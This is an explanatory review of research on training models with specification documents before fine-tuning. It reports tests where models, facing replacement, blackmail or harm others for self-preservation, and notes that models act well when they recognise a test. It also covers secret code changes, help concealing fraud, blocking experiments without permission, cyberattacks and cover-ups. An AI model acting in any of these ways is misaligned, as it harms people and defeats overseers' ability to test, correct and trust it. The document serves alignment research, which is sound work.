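If the documents raise the score by 10 points with or without the cheese data, the result is zero. A positive result means the documents have a larger effect when the cheese data follow. Of the 12 results (two values in six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the combined effect appeared for pro-American values but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per condition, compared with four in the original study, and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring.

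### Documents before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues then applied the method to safety. They wrote a specification explaining why a model should not harm others to preserve itself or its goals, and trained models on documents about the specification. Next, they fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations that followed it. The test resembled Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas. The model acted as an email agent and discovered that another system might soon replace it.

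For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on responses that included written reasoning, but not on the documents. The table gives the share of test cases in which each model misbehaved. The numbers in brackets are from Baines and colleagues, who retested the released models.

| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
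| Qwen3-32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made a large difference in both the original measurements and the repeat. For Qwen3, fine-tuning alone removed most of the misbehavior, and the further gain from the documents was 7 points in the original measurements and about 3 in the repeat.

The gain also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach similar misbehavior rates. But at the largest data sizes, Qwen3 did about equally well with or without the documents if its fine-tuning examples included reasoning. Enough well-reasoned examples may teach a model what it would otherwise learn from the documents. Both misbehavior rates were also close to zero,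 so the test may have been too easy to reveal a remaining difference.

Explaining the reasons for rules also made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time when the specification contained only rules, 12 percent when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2 percent when they instead added explanations of the values behind the rules. Both additions reduced misbehavior overall.

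### When a few examples favor another rule

In the cheese experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning data favored either value. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few examples favor one. Their models assigned crews to invented trading voyages and could either follow a charter that ignores cost or choose the cheapest crew.

The researchers first trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both rules gave the same answer. On new assignments where the rules gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the model followed the charter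 only 13 percent of the time.

Counting bits makes this reversal less surprising. Choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples. A model that kept to the charter would have to store 164 exceptions, and specifying which examples they are takes about 1,150 bits. The charter would have the shorter total description only if the documents had given it an advantage larger than about 1,150 bits. This is a problem for safety training because designers may want the model to treat such exceptions as mistakes. Baines and colleagues expect similar conflicts when real models are trained.

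In conversation, both versions of the model showed knowledge of the charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit, at about the same rates, but one of them usually chose the cheapest crew. Another model was trained on the charter documents and then through reinforcement learning on assignments that fit both rules. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning before choosing the cheapest crew. These models had memorized the charter's text, but it did not determine their choices.

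The documents did give some protection in the repeated safety experiment. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31 percent of cases if it had trained on the documents and in 65 percent if it had not. With no contradictory examples, the model trained on the documents misbehaved in 6 percent of cases.

Documents were less effective for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. In one experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so some of the apparent learning from stated principles came from the worked examples.

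### Recognizing a test

A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become much better at noticing tests. Behaving well when a situation looks like a test is a short rule that covers new cases, but it is not the intended one. A model following it would pass even a test very different from the training cases, provided it recognized the test. Training on staged dilemmas might teach this rule, since all the examples are staged.

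As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that had finished their initial training on general text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the training text could not have described them. A model could still notice that a situation is artificial. In a sample response after the advice training, the model rejects blackmail, saying it would violate Kyle's privacy and manipulate him, and doesn't mention a test. The researchers wanted this reasoning, but a model might not write down everything that affects its choice.

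Recognition can also increase misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues think that the earlier models treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continued the story. A high score could therefore overstate how much a model would misbehave in a real company, and a low score could understate it.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from several companies in new scenarios and still found misconduct, including secret changes to code and help with concealing fraud. In one scenario, Claude models often blocked or altered an experiment without permission, though they told the team. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary use. For their main examples, they chose runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test, but they warn that it might have recognized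 one without saying so.

If researchers can identify the internal activity that occurs when a model recognizes a test, they can suppress it and run the test again. A rise in misbehavior would suggest that the model's earlier low score depended on recognizing the test.

### How far the training reaches

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues at the same company, because a method can do much better than the alternatives and still leave many situations uncovered. Lindsey is judging training in general, while Kutasov's team compared particular datasets on particular tests. The team's own results with test-like cases are an example of poor generalization.

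Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover, and they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work as models grow. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards when its training encourages that. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on artificial documents does not protect a model against the broader misalignment that can follow from learning such exploits.

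Lindsey describes recent cases of unwanted behavior by Claude and other AIs, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Written reasoning may become less useful for investigating such cases, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to detect misalignment from a model's internal activity.
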